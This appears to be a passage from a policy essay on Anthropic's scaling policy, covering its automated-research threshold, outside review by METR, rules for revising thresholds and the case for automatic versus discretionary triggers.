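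The policy's strictest provisions depend on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the automated-research threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and is heavily redacted, at least one outside reviewer must examine the full report. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

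It is unclear whether the November declaration activated either provision. Anthropic said that its newest released model had not met the threshold, but that it expected future models to do so. The delay provision could apply to a model coming "imminently", but in a close race the company is unlikely to have clear evidence about its competitors. A trigger can therefore be met without starting the most important parts of its response. Anyone who writes a trigger should state, for each response, whether a forecast is enough to start it.

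### Letting an outsider judge

METR's November examination was much better evidence than Anthropic's own verdict, partly because METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything that mattered. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review published in October, was done under weaker terms. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it did neither, and the reviewers saw only the company's internal report.

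The policy also bars people with a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff from conducting formal reviews. The company asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has approved the choice of reviewers and can demand a review. After the August report, The Next Web wrote that the Trust had not yet demanded one.

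Under these arrangements, the company still decides whether anyone sees the evidence. A government could require the same access by law and let its own experts read the redacted parts. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena METR's full report, but that would help only in this case. An outside judge should also estimate the acceleration factor before seeing the company's figure, so that the company's figure does not influence the outside estimate.

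### Rules for revising a threshold

Thresholds will need revision, because nobody knew in 2023 what automated research would look like in 2026. Anthropic revises its thresholds fairly openly. Its board approves changes in consultation with the Trust, and the company publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, with a log of the changes and usually a reason for them.

Readers can't always tell from the log how much a change matters. On its website, Anthropic said the April clarification of the research threshold did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the policy's log, it called the revision mostly a clarification but acknowledged "some substantive changes". An outsider could settle the question by applying the old and new wordings to the same evidence and reporting both results.

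A change to another threshold shows why this would help. Until May, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. The new one covers AI that can substitute for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in August that its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said the new wording better tracks the danger it is worried about. That may be right, but the models might have met the old threshold.

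A government could adopt a few rules to keep revisions honest:

- Publish every change with its reason, and with the verdict that the old and new versions each give on the latest data.
- Keep the old version in force alongside the new one for two more readings.
- Once the indicator is close to the threshold, allow changes that make the trigger less sensitive only if an outside reviewer agrees.
- Let changes that make a cheap trigger more sensitive take effect immediately, since their false alarms cost little.

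The third rule would have applied to Anthropic's July revision if an indicator just below two counts as close to the threshold. It would have delayed the company by a few weeks at most.

### Automatic or discretionary firing

Anthropic's trigger is discretionary. The company decides whether the threshold has been crossed by judging what it expects, what is plausible and what caused the acceleration. An automatic trigger would start the response as soon as the reading crossed the threshold.

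Anthropic's own history is a good argument for discretion. Its first policy, from 2023, automatically required stricter safeguards for models that could replicate and adapt autonomously. By October 2024 the company had concluded that the levels of this ability it first considered did not justify those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to further tests. If models had reached the threshold before this change, the automatic rule would have caused a false alarm. Anthropic also replaced its fixed list of tests, which could miss new dangers or be overly cautious, with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold.

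The experience of 2026 also supports using an automatic threshold. Whoever applies a discretionary one can wait for better evidence, but a company about to sell shares has commercial reasons to time its decision. It isn't obvious whether those reasons favored an earlier or a later decision here, since investors might welcome a doubling in speed or worry about the restrictions that could follow. With an automatic rule, nobody would have had to guess at the company's motives.

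An audit could start automatically whenever the upper end of the estimated range for acceleration exceeds twofold. A hold would need a decision by a named official, because a mistaken hold would do more harm than a mistaken audit. The law could give the official 30 days after the audit to decide and require written reasons for either choice. An outsider should calculate the range, because a company could otherwise avoid audits by reporting a narrow one.

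This rule would have required an audit of Anthropic in August, based on the private estimate. METR began one on 12 August, at about the right time, without any such rule. But the audit depended on Anthropic's agreement, and a company that didn't want to learn the findings, or didn't want others to learn them, could have refused.
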